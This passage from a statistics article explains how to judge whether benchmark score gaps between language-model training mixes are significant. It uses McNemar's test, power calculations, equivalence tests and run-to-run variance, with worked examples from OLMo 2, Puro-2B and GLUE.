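| 27 | 19 to 8 | 5.0 points | 0.052 |
| 51 | 31 to 20 | 7.0 points | 0.16 |
| 101 | 56 to 45 | 9.8 points | 0.32 |

The same two scores can thus be strong evidence for the + Math mix or next to none.

### McNemar's test

The p-values in the table come from a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the questions on which the models agree, because they do not show which model is better. If neither mix is better, each discordant question is like a flip of a fair coin, equally likely to favour either model. The p-value is the probability that one fair flip per discordant question would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

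With 25 discordant questions, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. Of these, 726,206 (2.2%) have seven heads or fewer, and the same number have seven tails or fewer, so a split of 18 to 7 has a p-value of 0.043. With 27 discordant questions, the split would be 19 to 8 and the p-value 0.052. The gap between 52.0% and 46.5% is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagree on 25 or fewer of the 200 questions.

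Wang gives an equivalent description of the test, in which a mixed model answers each question with one model's answer or the other's, chosen by a coin flip. If these random choices often produce a gap as large as the observed one, the observed gap is not significant.

The exact test is somewhat strict, because splits come in whole questions. With 27 discordant questions, a 19 to 8 split just misses the 5% level, so the least lopsided split that passes is 20 to 7. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided 1.9% of the time. Under the mid-P version of the test, which counts half the probability of the observed split, the 11-question gap is significant at the 5% level with up to 29 discordant questions. Under the bell-curve formula, the limit is 31. For this pair of scores, the choice of test matters only if the number of discordant questions is between 27 and 31.

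### The six-question floor

The coin flips also set a minimum size for a significant gap. A gap of a given size has its lowest p-value when all the discordant questions favour the same model, because further discordant questions that split evenly between the models leave the gap unchanged but raise the p-value. Five fair flips all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, and six do so with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. A gap of five questions therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level under the exact test. On 200 questions, the smallest gap that can be significant is six questions, or 3 points, even if the models agree on all the others.

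The normal approximation is unreliable with so few questions. If the two mixes disagreed on four questions and all four favored the same mix, it would count the difference as significant, although four fair coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. The mid-P test would count a five-to-none split as significant, although five fair flips all land the same way one time in sixteen.

A gap of six questions is significant only if no question favors the lower-scoring mix, since a split of seven to one gives a p-value of 0.07. A larger gap can be significant even if some questions favor the lower-scoring mix.

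| Gap (questions) | Gap on 200 questions | Most discordant questions allowed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2.5 points or less | Never significant |
| 6 | 3.0 points | 6 (6 to 0) |
| 7 | 3.5 points | 9 (8 to 1) |
| 8 | 4.0 points | 12 (10 to 2) |
| 9 | 4.5 points | 17 (13 to 4) |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 20 (15 to 5) |
| 11 | 5.5 points | 25 (18 to 7) |
| 12 | 6.0 points | 30 (21 to 9) |

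Several of OLMo 2's comparisons show differences too small to be significant. OLMo 2 concludes from its second microanneal experiment that some duplication of the math data helps, but the best run with repeated data beat the single copy by only five questions. In the third experiment, doubling the rewritten TinyGSM problems raised the number of correct answers from 131 to 140. That gain could be significant, but only if the two models disagreed on no more than 17 of the 200 questions.

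The floor is six questions whatever the size of the test, so it is fewer percentage points on a larger test. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, it is less than half a point.

### What pairing gains in practice

Wang calculates the gain for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers to each problem.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap with p < 0.05 |
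|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing alone reduces the margin of error as much as averaging alone, and using both reduces it far more, because pairing reduces question noise and averaging reduces answer noise. Pairing takes no extra computation if the developer has kept the per-question results, but averaging does.

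The gain can be larger still between closely related models, such as those trained on different mixes from a shared checkpoint. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One run was ahead at every step of the training curve. When Wang redrew the tasks at random and treated the two scores as unpaired, the other run came out ahead on many of the draws. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, still short of significance. Averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging helped this much because, in these runs, question noise in the gap was only about one-sixth as large as answer noise.

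With enough repeats, any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, however small. Wang therefore advises developers to decide separately how large a difference must be to matter.

For developers who have not done a paired analysis, Wang offers a rule of thumb drawn from more than 100,000 pairs of models. The paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one score, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores. A simple explanation assumes that two equally good models have the same chance u of solving any given question, with u varying from question to question. They then disagree on that question with probability 2u(1 − u). If u follows the U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall accuracy, this probability averages p(1 − p). Two models that both score about 50% would then disagree on a quarter of the questions,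 or 50 out of 200, through answer noise alone.

The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the scores of models that do little better or worse than random guessing are nearly uncorrelated, so the unpaired error fits them better. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced answer noise but increased question noise, and the total stayed about the same.

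### Discordant counts from a real comparison

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts for two models that differ only in how they were pretrained. Puro-2B is a family of 2-billion-parameter models that a group at Tsinghua University trained on consumer graphics cards. Both variants continued from the same checkpoint and trained for another 960 billion tokens on data from the same pool. The UD variant was trained on the data in random order while the learning rate fell. The CMA variant was trained on the lower-rated part of each source first and the higher-rated part last. Its learning rate stayed constant near the end, and the final model is an average of six late checkpoints.

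Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned both variants on the same data, about 90% of it math in the style of GSM8K, and tested them on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with greedy decoding. They did this three times, changing the order of the fine-tuning data each time. CMA averaged 68.66% and the other variant 66.89%, a difference of 1.77 points. CMA's lead ranged from 1.36 to 2.12 points across the three runs. The margins and p-values below are calculated from their published counts.

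| Repetition | Only CMA right | Only UD right | CMA's lead | Unpaired margin | Paired margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 114 | 1.82 points | 3.6 points | 2.4 points | 0.15 |
| 2 | 160 | 132 | 2.12 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.11 |
| 3 | 147 | 129 | 1.36 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.31 |

Pairing cuts the margin of error by about a third, but the difference is not significant in any single repetition, even on a test more than six times the size of GSM\*. On 200 questions, a lead of 1.77 points would be three or four questions, which is too few to be significant.

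CMA did win all three times. It also won all three repetitions of a second experiment, in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the models for longer on math and code. Its average lead there was 2.02 points, and its lead in one repetition, 136 questions to 93, is clearly significant (p = 0.006). Luo and colleagues conclude that the CMA variant is better at math, and six wins out of six support that conclusion.

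The six results are not independent, however, because they all use the same 1,319 questions and the same two pretrained models. If the questions happened to suit CMA, they would favour it every time. For the first experiment, the margin of error of the average lead is between 1.4 points, if the chance effect of the questions was unrelated across the three repetitions, and 2.5 points, if it was the same each time. The lead of 1.77 points falls between these figures, so they don't settle whether it exceeds the margin. That would require the per-question results of all three repetitions, averaged for each question before computing the error.

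The counts also agree well with Wang's rule. The two variants disagreed on 19% to 22% of the questions in the first experiment, and the rule predicts 22% for models that score about 68%. The correlation between the two variants' marks ranged from 0.49 to 0.56.

### When a paper gives only two percentages

A reader who has only two scores on the same questions can sometimes rule out a significant difference by converting the percentages to numbers of correct answers. If those numbers differ by fewer than six, the difference is not significant under the exact test, regardless of the results on individual questions.

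Next, the reader can compare the gap with the unpaired margin. A larger gap is significant as long as the two models' marks are not negatively correlated. Chandrahas ran an unpaired test on the nine MMLU scores from Meta's report, which doesn't include per-question results. After a correction for testing all 36 possible pairs, the test found no significant difference for three of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, with gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Chandrahas calls this count an upper bound, because a paired test would be more sensitive if the same questions tend to be hard for every model.

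Some comparisons don't need the assumption about correlation, because the two models' scores limit the number of discordant questions. That number can be at most the sum of the models' correct answers or, if that exceeds n, the sum of their wrong answers. Among OLMo 2's general mixes, the best one without the added math or instruction data got 61 questions right, and the worst one with such data got 92. Even if all 153 of those correct answers were on discordant questions, the p-value would be 0.015. Question noise is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in scores between the mixes with the added data and those without it.

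If a gap falls between the floor and the unpaired margin, judging its significance requires an estimate of how often the two models disagree. The gap between 52.0% and 46.5% is significant only if they disagree on at most 12.5% of the questions. Wang's rule suggests about 25% at this level of accuracy, and the Puro-2B variants disagreed on about 20%. Either figure would give a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, so the gap is probably not significant.

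This guess could be wrong. OLMo 2's mixes trained for only 50 billion tokens after their shared checkpoint, compared with 960 billion for the Puro-2B variants, so the two OLMo 2 models may agree with each other more often. However, only one of the OLMo 2 mixes included instruction data, which may have changed which problems each model could solve.

Authors can publish b and c for each comparison they rely on, so that readers don't have to guess. Miller recommends reporting the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores, which also works for tests with partial credit or several answers per question.

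## What "within the margin of error" does and does not show

Walsh and colleagues compare PT Mix with the filtered web mix Web FT7-FW2. They report that the filtered mix is 1.2 points better on the multiple-choice average, 1.3 points better on MMLU, slightly worse on free-form answers, and "within margin of error" on GSM\*, where it got three more questions right. All the mixes they tried next used the filtered pages.

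A reader can draw four conclusions from the phrase, each resting on the one before:

1. The gap is smaller than the margin of error.
2. Chance alone could produce a gap of this size.
3. The two mixes are equally good at math.
4. The choice between them can rest on the other benchmarks.

The gap is smaller than the margin, whichever margin Walsh and colleagues meant. The unpaired margin for these two scores is 8.8 points. The paired margin is 6.2 points if the correlation between the two models' marks is 0.5, and it would still be 1.7 points if the models disagreed on only three questions. Chance could easily produce the gap, since two equally good mixes would differ by three questions or more about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time.

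A gap within the margin of error does not show that the mixes are equally good, because question noise can hide a real difference. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from −7.3 to +10.3 points unpaired, or from −4.7 to +7.7 points paired with a correlation of 0.5. Even the two Tülu mixes that tied at 73 of 200 questions right could differ in true accuracy by up to about 7 points at that correlation.

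Choosing a mix by its scores on other benchmarks therefore also assumes that the developer could accept a loss in math of 5 to 7 points. The gain on MMLU is better established, because MMLU is a far larger test and the unpaired margin of error for that gap is only 1.1 points. A developer who cared equally about math and general knowledge would still be trading a probable gain of about one point for a possible loss several times larger.

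For OLMo 2, a few points at this stage plausibly mattered less than they would in a finished model, because the team was about to add math data, which raised the score by 35 points in one microanneal. A weakness left by the web pages could still have outlasted the math training.

### OLMo 2's other verdicts on GSM\*

Walsh and colleagues interpret several other gaps on the same 200 questions without stating a margin. The intervals below are calculated from their scores and cover only the noise from the choice of questions.

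| Comparison | Gap in points (questions) | Their reading | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT Mix → Web FT7-FW2 | +1.5 (3) | Within margin of error | −7.3 to +10.3 | −4.7 to +7.7 |
| Checkpoint → PT Mix | −1.5 (3) | No improvement | −10.3 to +7.3 | −7.7 to +4.7 |
| Checkpoint → TinyGSM-Inline | −3.5 (7) | The data "degrades" the score | −12.2 to +5.2 | −9.6 to +2.6 |
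| One copy of the math → two copies | +2.5 (5) | Some duplication helps | −6.9 to +11.9 | −4.1 to +9.1 |
| + Math + Ins → + Math | +5.5 (11) | "Slightly better" | −4.3 to +15.3 | −1.4 to +12.4 |
| Checkpoint → Math 35/65 | +35.0 (70) | Math data helps | +25.9 to +44.1 | +28.5 to +41.5 |

Every interval except the last includes zero, yet the differences are interpreted variously as a tie, a gain or a loss. Walsh and colleagues cited the margin of error when the filtered mix scored three questions more than PT Mix, but when PT Mix scored three questions fewer than the checkpoint, they wrote that annealing brings notable improvements on the other averages but not on math. The math score did not rise, but the interval is consistent with a true gain of more than 4 points, which is about what annealing added to the multiple-choice average.

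The claim that code-style TinyGSM data harms the score is based on a difference of seven questions. That difference would be significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most nine of the 200 questions. In the same experiment, the model trained on the version rewritten in ordinary language got 81 more questions right than the model trained on the code version. Chance variation in the questions cannot explain a gap that large, although the rewritten run also had twice as many tokens.

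The table's weakest case is for duplicating the math data. A second copy raised the score by only five questions, a gap that cannot reach significance under the exact test, and four copies scored a point lower than two. The discussion reports the gain from the second copy as 5 points instead of 2.5 because it gives the score of one copy as 61, which is the score of the Math 10/90 run, instead of 63.5. Even a true ten-question gap would be significant only if the models disagreed on no more than 20 questions.

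Walsh and colleagues are most cautious about a learning-rate experiment in which the higher of two rates scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, and they ask for more study before anyone relies on the result. Scores on 200 questions change in steps of half a point, so the 2.8-point gap presumably comes from a larger set. On the full test of 1,319 questions, the paired margin at a correlation of 0.5 is at most 2.7 points. By that measure, the evidence for this result is stronger than the evidence for the results they accept on duplication and on the harm done by code.

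They also tested "soups", which average the parameters of three models trained on the same mix with the data in different orders. They report that a soup always matches or beats the best of its three models. On GSM\*, five of the six soups did so, by zero to eight questions. The sixth scored 43.0%, against 60.5% for its best model, a loss of 35 questions. This is the only one of the six gaps that question noise cannot plausibly explain. It may be a misprint, because that soup improved on all three other measures.

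This caution is unnecessary for the large effects. Even if the checkpoint and the Math 35/65 model never solved the same question, the questions that only one of them solved would split 127 to 57, and a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a million tries. The Math 10/90 run, at 61.0%, is almost as far above the checkpoint. Walsh and colleagues can therefore conclude that even a small share of math in the blend helps a great deal. The 35% and 10% runs differ by only five problems, so the data don't show whether 35% is better.

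### What 200 questions can detect

The power of a comparison is the probability that it finds a significant gap when a true gap of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap for which the comparison reaches this power, and a developer can calculate it before training anything.

The calculation has two steps. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% of measured gaps to pass the threshold, the true gap must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

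minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

If two models' per-question results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between their scores equals that of a single score. For two models that score about 63.5% on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.4 points and the minimum detectable difference is 9.5 points. With the same number of questions, the minimum detectable difference is 8.9 points at a score of 28.5% and 9.9 points at 50%. For models that score 63.5%, the full GSM8K test reduces it to 3.7 points, and detecting a true gap of 2 points would take about 4,500 questions.

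This figure applies to true gaps, not measured ones. A measured gap of 7 points can be significant on GSM\*, where the threshold is 6.7. But a mix that is truly 7 points better will score less than 6.7 points higher almost half the time, and the developer will then miss the difference.

In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) replace the correlation with d, the rate at which two models disagree, which gives 2.8 × √(d/n). They apply this version to models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which developers often describe as performing about as well as the originals. They point out that a report of a "small" effect mixes two claims, that the true effect is small and that the test could not have detected a small effect.

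The team measured 16 gaps between original and compressed models, on 500 questions each, and the largest was 3.2 points. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, the minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points, and all 16 gaps are smaller than that. If they disagree on 5%, it is 2.8 points, and the largest gap exceeds it. The team had not kept the per-question results, so it could not tell which rate was right. On GSM\*, a 20% disagreement rate, like that of the Puro-2B variants, gives a minimum detectable difference of 8.9 points.

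Asking each question several times also reduces the minimum detectable difference, from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten in Miller's example of 198 questions. Correcting the slip described above in Miller's variance calculation changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8. The one-answer figures are higher than 9.5 because Miller applies the correlation of 0.5 to the two models' chances of solving each question. Once answer noise is included, the correlation between single marks is only one-sixth.

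Power is the chance that a test will find a true gap significant, but a developer choosing a mix may care more about how often the worse mix will score higher. If the true gap is δ, this happens when noise lowers the measured gap by more than δ. The probability is Φ(−δ/SE), where SE is the standard error of the measured gap and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. For a true gap of 2 points on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.4 points and the probability is Φ(−0.59), or 28%. On 1,319 questions, the standard error is 1.33 points and the probability is Φ(−1.51), or 7%.

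| True gap | Worse mix scores higher, 200 questions | Worse mix scores higher, 1,319 questions | Power, 200 questions | Power, 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% | 23% | 6% | 12% |
| 2 points | 28% | 7% | 9% | 33% |
| 5 points | 7% | under 0.1% | 31% | 96% |
| 10 points | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 84% | over 99% |

These figures assume scores near 63.5%, a correlation of 0.5, and an even split of ties. A true gap of 2 points would produce an exact tie on GSM\* about 5% of the time.

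A developer can estimate the disagreement rate from earlier pairs of models and use it to decide how large the next development subset needs to be. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, compared the models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, on its development and test questions. Agreement rates between pairs of models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99.

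### How common low power is

When Card and colleagues were writing, researchers measured progress on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and a new model typically beat the previous best by about a point. For each test, they estimated the minimum detectable difference between a new model and the best one at the time, and compared it with the average improvement claimed in papers.

| GLUE test | Test questions | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
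|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

Most of the papers did not report a significance test. Card and colleagues used the typical size of improvements and the typical agreement between models to predict that only 46% of the claimed improvements had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

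The problem persists in evaluations newer than GLUE. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight suites of safety-test prompts. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, the power to detect the improvement ranges from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model, even in a test that looks only for improvement. This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, so a paired test might need fewer.

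### Exaggerated gaps and wrong signs

When power is low, a developer who ignores all but the significant gaps will see few false alarms but will tend to overestimate the gaps that remain. On GSM\*, at scores near 63.5%, a gap must measure at least 6.7 points to be significant. A mix that is truly 2 points better passes the test only when chance inflates its measured lead to more than three times its true size.

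Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two quantities. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The wrong-sign rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Both follow from the normal distribution, given an assumed true effect and a standard error.

| True gap on 200 questions | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong-sign rate |
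|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.0 points | 8.0 | 20% |
| 2 points | 8.2 points | 4.1 | 6% |
| 5 points | 8.9 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 11.0 points | 1.1 | close to 0 |

Observed gaps that reach significance average about 8 points, whether the true gap is 1 or 2 points. On the full GSM8K test, significant observed gaps average about 3.5 points when the true gap is 2, which is still too large but much closer.

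One of Gelman and Carlin's examples has almost the same standard error as GSM\*. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child, compared with 48% of other parents. The 8-point gap had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. Research on births had found that most influences shift the share of girls by at most 2 points. If attractiveness shifted it by as much as 1 point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

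The true effect assumed in this calculation has to come from evidence outside the study. Using the survey's own 8 points would make the design look adequate, because only large estimates pass the threshold. For training mixes, that evidence could be the gaps that similar changes produced on larger tests. For example, the two pretraining methods for Puro-2B differed by about 2 points on 1,319 questions.

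*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows mathematically that the exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, so it shrinks as power rises. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of clinical trials at 13%, and at that power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. GSM\* has less power, 9%, to detect a true gap of 2 points.

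Statisticians disagree about how useful these two measures are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, whose title uses Gelman and Carlin's names for wrong signs and exaggeration, accepts them for teaching but argues that they are poor tools for designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends that researchers report the critical effect size, the smallest measured effect that could have been significant, and test against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero. Gelman partly agrees, writing in a 2016 blog post, *More on my paper with John Carlin*, that he would not typically use the tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because Gelman and Carlin's article recommends the calculations both before and after collecting data.

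For GSM\* the critical effect size is the same 6.7 points. A developer who reports it along with a significant gap of, say, 8 points warns readers that a gap smaller than 6.7 points would not have been significant.

### When one gap is significant and another is not

Comparing the outcomes of significance tests can also mislead a developer. To show that two mixes differ, the developer has to test the gap between them. Suppose that a baseline mix had scored 42.0% on GSM\*. The + Math mix, at 52.0%, would beat it by 10 points, with an unpaired p-value of 0.04. The + Math + Ins mix, at 46.5%, would beat it by 4.5 points, with a p-value of 0.36. But the two mixes differ from each other by 5.5 points, with an unpaired p-value of 0.27, so a developer would be wrong to conclude that adding math data works and that adding math and instruction data together does not. Gelman and Hal Stern described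 this error in a 2006 article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with two methods: GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and RFT, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers. Switching from easy problems to a mixture of easy and hard ones raised RFT's score by 3.7 points and GRPO's by 4.4. Only RFT's gain met the significance standard Chaudhry had set in advance, because GRPO's scores varied more between training runs. Chaudhry notes that the two gains are similar in size and calls the evidence for GRPO inconclusive, rather than concluding that mixed problems help only RFT.

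The same study handles a negative result more carefully than OLMo 2 does. RFT did 2.7 points worse on a curated set of problems than on the full set, with an interval from −5.2 to 0.0. Re-evaluating the same run on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry concludes that curation does not help RFT, but not that it hurts. OLMo 2 should have described TinyGSM-Inline's 3.5-point deficit at least as cautiously, because its interval reaches well above zero.

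### Choosing a mix without a significant gap

This does not mean that the OLMo 2 team chose badly. A developer has to train the final model on some mix. If two mixes cost the same and nothing else distinguishes them, the one with the higher score is the better guess, even if it leads by a single question. Question noise is as likely to favour one as the other, so a higher score makes a mix more likely to be the better one, even if only slightly.

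Following this rule loses the developer few points on average. If the true gap is δ, the developer loses δ points whenever the worse mix scores higher, so the average loss is δ × Φ(−δ/SE). This is small when δ is small, because a wrong pick loses few points, and when δ is large, because wrong picks are rare. The average loss is largest when δ is 0.75 standard errors, where it equals 0.17 standard errors. On GSM\* that is a true gap of about 2.6 points and an average loss of about 0.6 points.

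Insisting on significance can be much worse. If a developer keeps the current mix unless a new one is significantly better, and the new mix is truly 5.6 points better, the developer fails to switch about 62% of the time and loses about 3.5 points on average. That caution is worthwhile only if switching has drawbacks, such as licensing fees for a new data source or the risk of harm to other skills. A developer who can express those drawbacks in points of accuracy can require the estimated gain to exceed them.

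This argument covers only two candidates, and the loss grows when a developer picks the best of many. It also counts only noise from the choice of questions, but differences between training runs make the real standard error larger. Finally, it assumes that the score on GSM\* measures what the developer wants.

Pooling several benchmarks can strengthen a weak signal on one of them, but only if they measure the same thing. The usual method is to average the gaps, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. For PT Mix and Web FT7-FW2, the MMLU gap would get about 60 times the weight of the GSM\* gap, so the combined figure would mostly reflect MMLU. A mix can do better on one of these benchmarks without doing better on the other. In Walsh and colleagues' results, the + Math mix scored 23.5 points higher than Web FT7-FW2 on GSM\* but 0.8 points lower on MMLU. Pooling can support a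 judgment that the filtered web pages are better overall, but it adds almost no evidence about their effect on math. Combining GSM\* with other sets of arithmetic problems would add more.

Publishing a claim that one mix is better requires stronger evidence than choosing a mix does. If true gaps between mixes like these follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best estimate of a true gap is the measured gap multiplied by 2²/(2² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the measured gap. At a correlation of 0.5, the filtered web mix's measured lead of 1.5 points shrinks to about 0.4, with a 60% chance that the mix is truly better at math. The 5.5-point lead of + Math over + Math + Ins shrinks to about 1.3, with a 78% chance that + Math is truly better.

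A 60% chance that a mix is better is a good enough reason for a developer to pick it, but researchers who published such leads as findings would be wrong four times in ten. The developer also knows the consequences of a wrong choice and can reverse it in the next round, whereas readers who conclude that duplicating math data helps will apply that lesson to other models and budgets. Walsh and colleagues write in their discussion that the result suggests some gains, but in the heading above it they state plainly that some duplication is beneficial. They could have accurately written "We used two copies because that run scored highest" without claiming anything more.

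### Showing that two mixes are close

A developer who wants to say that two mixes are equally good at math needs an equivalence test. The developer first fixes a tolerance, the largest gap that would not matter, before seeing the scores. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The first is used to rule out that the new mix is worse by the tolerance or more, and the second to rule out that it is better by that much or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the mixes are equivalent within that tolerance. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the tolerance.

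An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. A small sample makes it easy to find "no significant difference" in an ordinary test, but in an equivalence test it gives a wide interval, so the test fails to show equivalence.

For PT Mix and Web FT7-FW2, the 90% interval at a correlation of 0.5 runs from −3.7 to +6.7 points. The scores could therefore establish equivalence only if the developer had already declared a tolerance of about 7 points, or 9 points without pairing. Showing that two mixes are within 2 points of each other on 200 questions would require the two models to disagree on no more than about four of them.

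Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a test requires. The formula is

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) × √d / m)²,

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and m is the tolerance. It assumes that the true gap is zero, and a real gap pushes the number up. Among 24 comparisons of compressed models with their originals on GSM8K, the median disagreement rate was 7.7%, which gives 1,184 questions for a tolerance of 2 points. For two compressed versions of one model that disagreed on 17.7% of questions, it gives 2,730. Difficulty matters less than disagreement. GPQA, a hard set of science questions, needs 749 for the same tolerance, and the easier MMLU needs 2,164.

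These numbers are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. The 0.84 is right when a single one-sided test has to succeed, but here two one-sided tests must both succeed on the same data, so the formula gives only 60% power when the true gap is zero. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and raises every figure by about 39%, so the 1,184 questions become about 1,640. Comparing two training mixes whose models disagree on 20% of questions would take about 4,300 questions for a tolerance of 2 points, more than three times the size of the GSM8K test set, and about 690 for a tolerance of 5 points.

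Two scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, sets a tolerance of 10 points for the gap between a model's scores in the two languages. All 12 models tested met it. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles, McNemar's test found a significant gap for four of the models, but none of those gaps exceeded 4.8 points. An ordinary significance test alone would have shown only that those four models do better in one language.

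Developers who claim equivalence rarely test for it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, drawn from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a tolerance stated in advance or with per-question results for the tasks it relied on. Equal scores are also weak evidence of equivalence. In a larger set of 1,707 comparisons, 145 pairs of models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those pairs the two models differed in which questions they got right.

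## Variation between training runs on the same mix

A comparison of two mixes can support the claim that one trained model is better than the other, or the broader claim that one mix is better, so that a developer who trained on both again could expect the same winner. The margins of error calculated so far apply only to the first claim, because they measure how much the scores of two finished models would change with other questions or other answers. Walsh and colleagues trained one model on each mix, so their scores combine the effect of the data with chance variation from a single training run.

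Suppose the developer had trained on the + Math mix twice from the same checkpoint, shuffling the data differently the second time, and could test both models on unlimited questions with unlimited answers to each. Question noise and answer noise would vanish, but the two models would still have different parameters and so different true accuracies, perhaps 51% and 53%. The developer would be right to call the second model better, but could not attribute the difference to the mix, because both models were trained on the same one.

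The usual measure of run noise is σ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs on the same mix. The gap between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If σ is 1 point, the two runs will differ by more than 2 points about 16% of the time.

### How two runs come to differ

Training uses random numbers to set the parameters' starting values and to shuffle the data. A number called the seed determines these random numbers, so developers usually repeat a run by changing only the seed. The stopping point also affects a model's score, which rises and falls from one training step to the next. OLMo 2's mid-training runs all continued from the same checkpoint, so they shared their starting values and differed in the data and its order.

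Training runs on the same mix can score differently, even with the same seed. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a question-answering system trained by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful practice attempts. The scores of three runs that differed only in the order and grouping of the training questions had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. A fourth run reused one of the seeds and still scored 0.10 points differently, because processors don't always add up numbers in the same order and the practice attempts involve chance.

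Occasionally a training run goes badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where training error had also spiked. Walsh and colleagues saw similar spikes while developing OLMo 2 and often traced them to long stretches of repeated text. The same stretch could cause a spike under one data order but not after reshuffling.

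On multiple-choice tests, van der Wal and colleagues also measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ settled at about 0.5. A developer who compares two models question by question will therefore find many questions on which they disagree, even if both were trained on the same mix.

### Run noise in pretraining

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting values. They wanted to know how large a score gap between two pretraining mixes must be to exceed what a new seed alone can produce. The table compares their standard deviations between runs with the standard error from the questions, both averaged over 21 checkpoints per run.

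| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 points | 2.03 points |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 points | 1.40 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 points | 0.44 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 points | 0.55 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 points | 0.37 points |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval, but they compare one standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. The standard deviation between seeds exceeds one standard error on five of the 14 tests they list, all of which have more than 3,600 questions. A larger test reduces the standard error but not the variation between seeds.

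Madaan and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.52 points in GSM8K scores between their ten final checkpoints. This figure transfers poorly to OLMo 2, because their lightly trained models got only 4.1% of the problems right. It also overstates run noise, because equally skilled models disagree on some questions and so score differently on any finite test. By Wang's rule of thumb, that alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.39 points.

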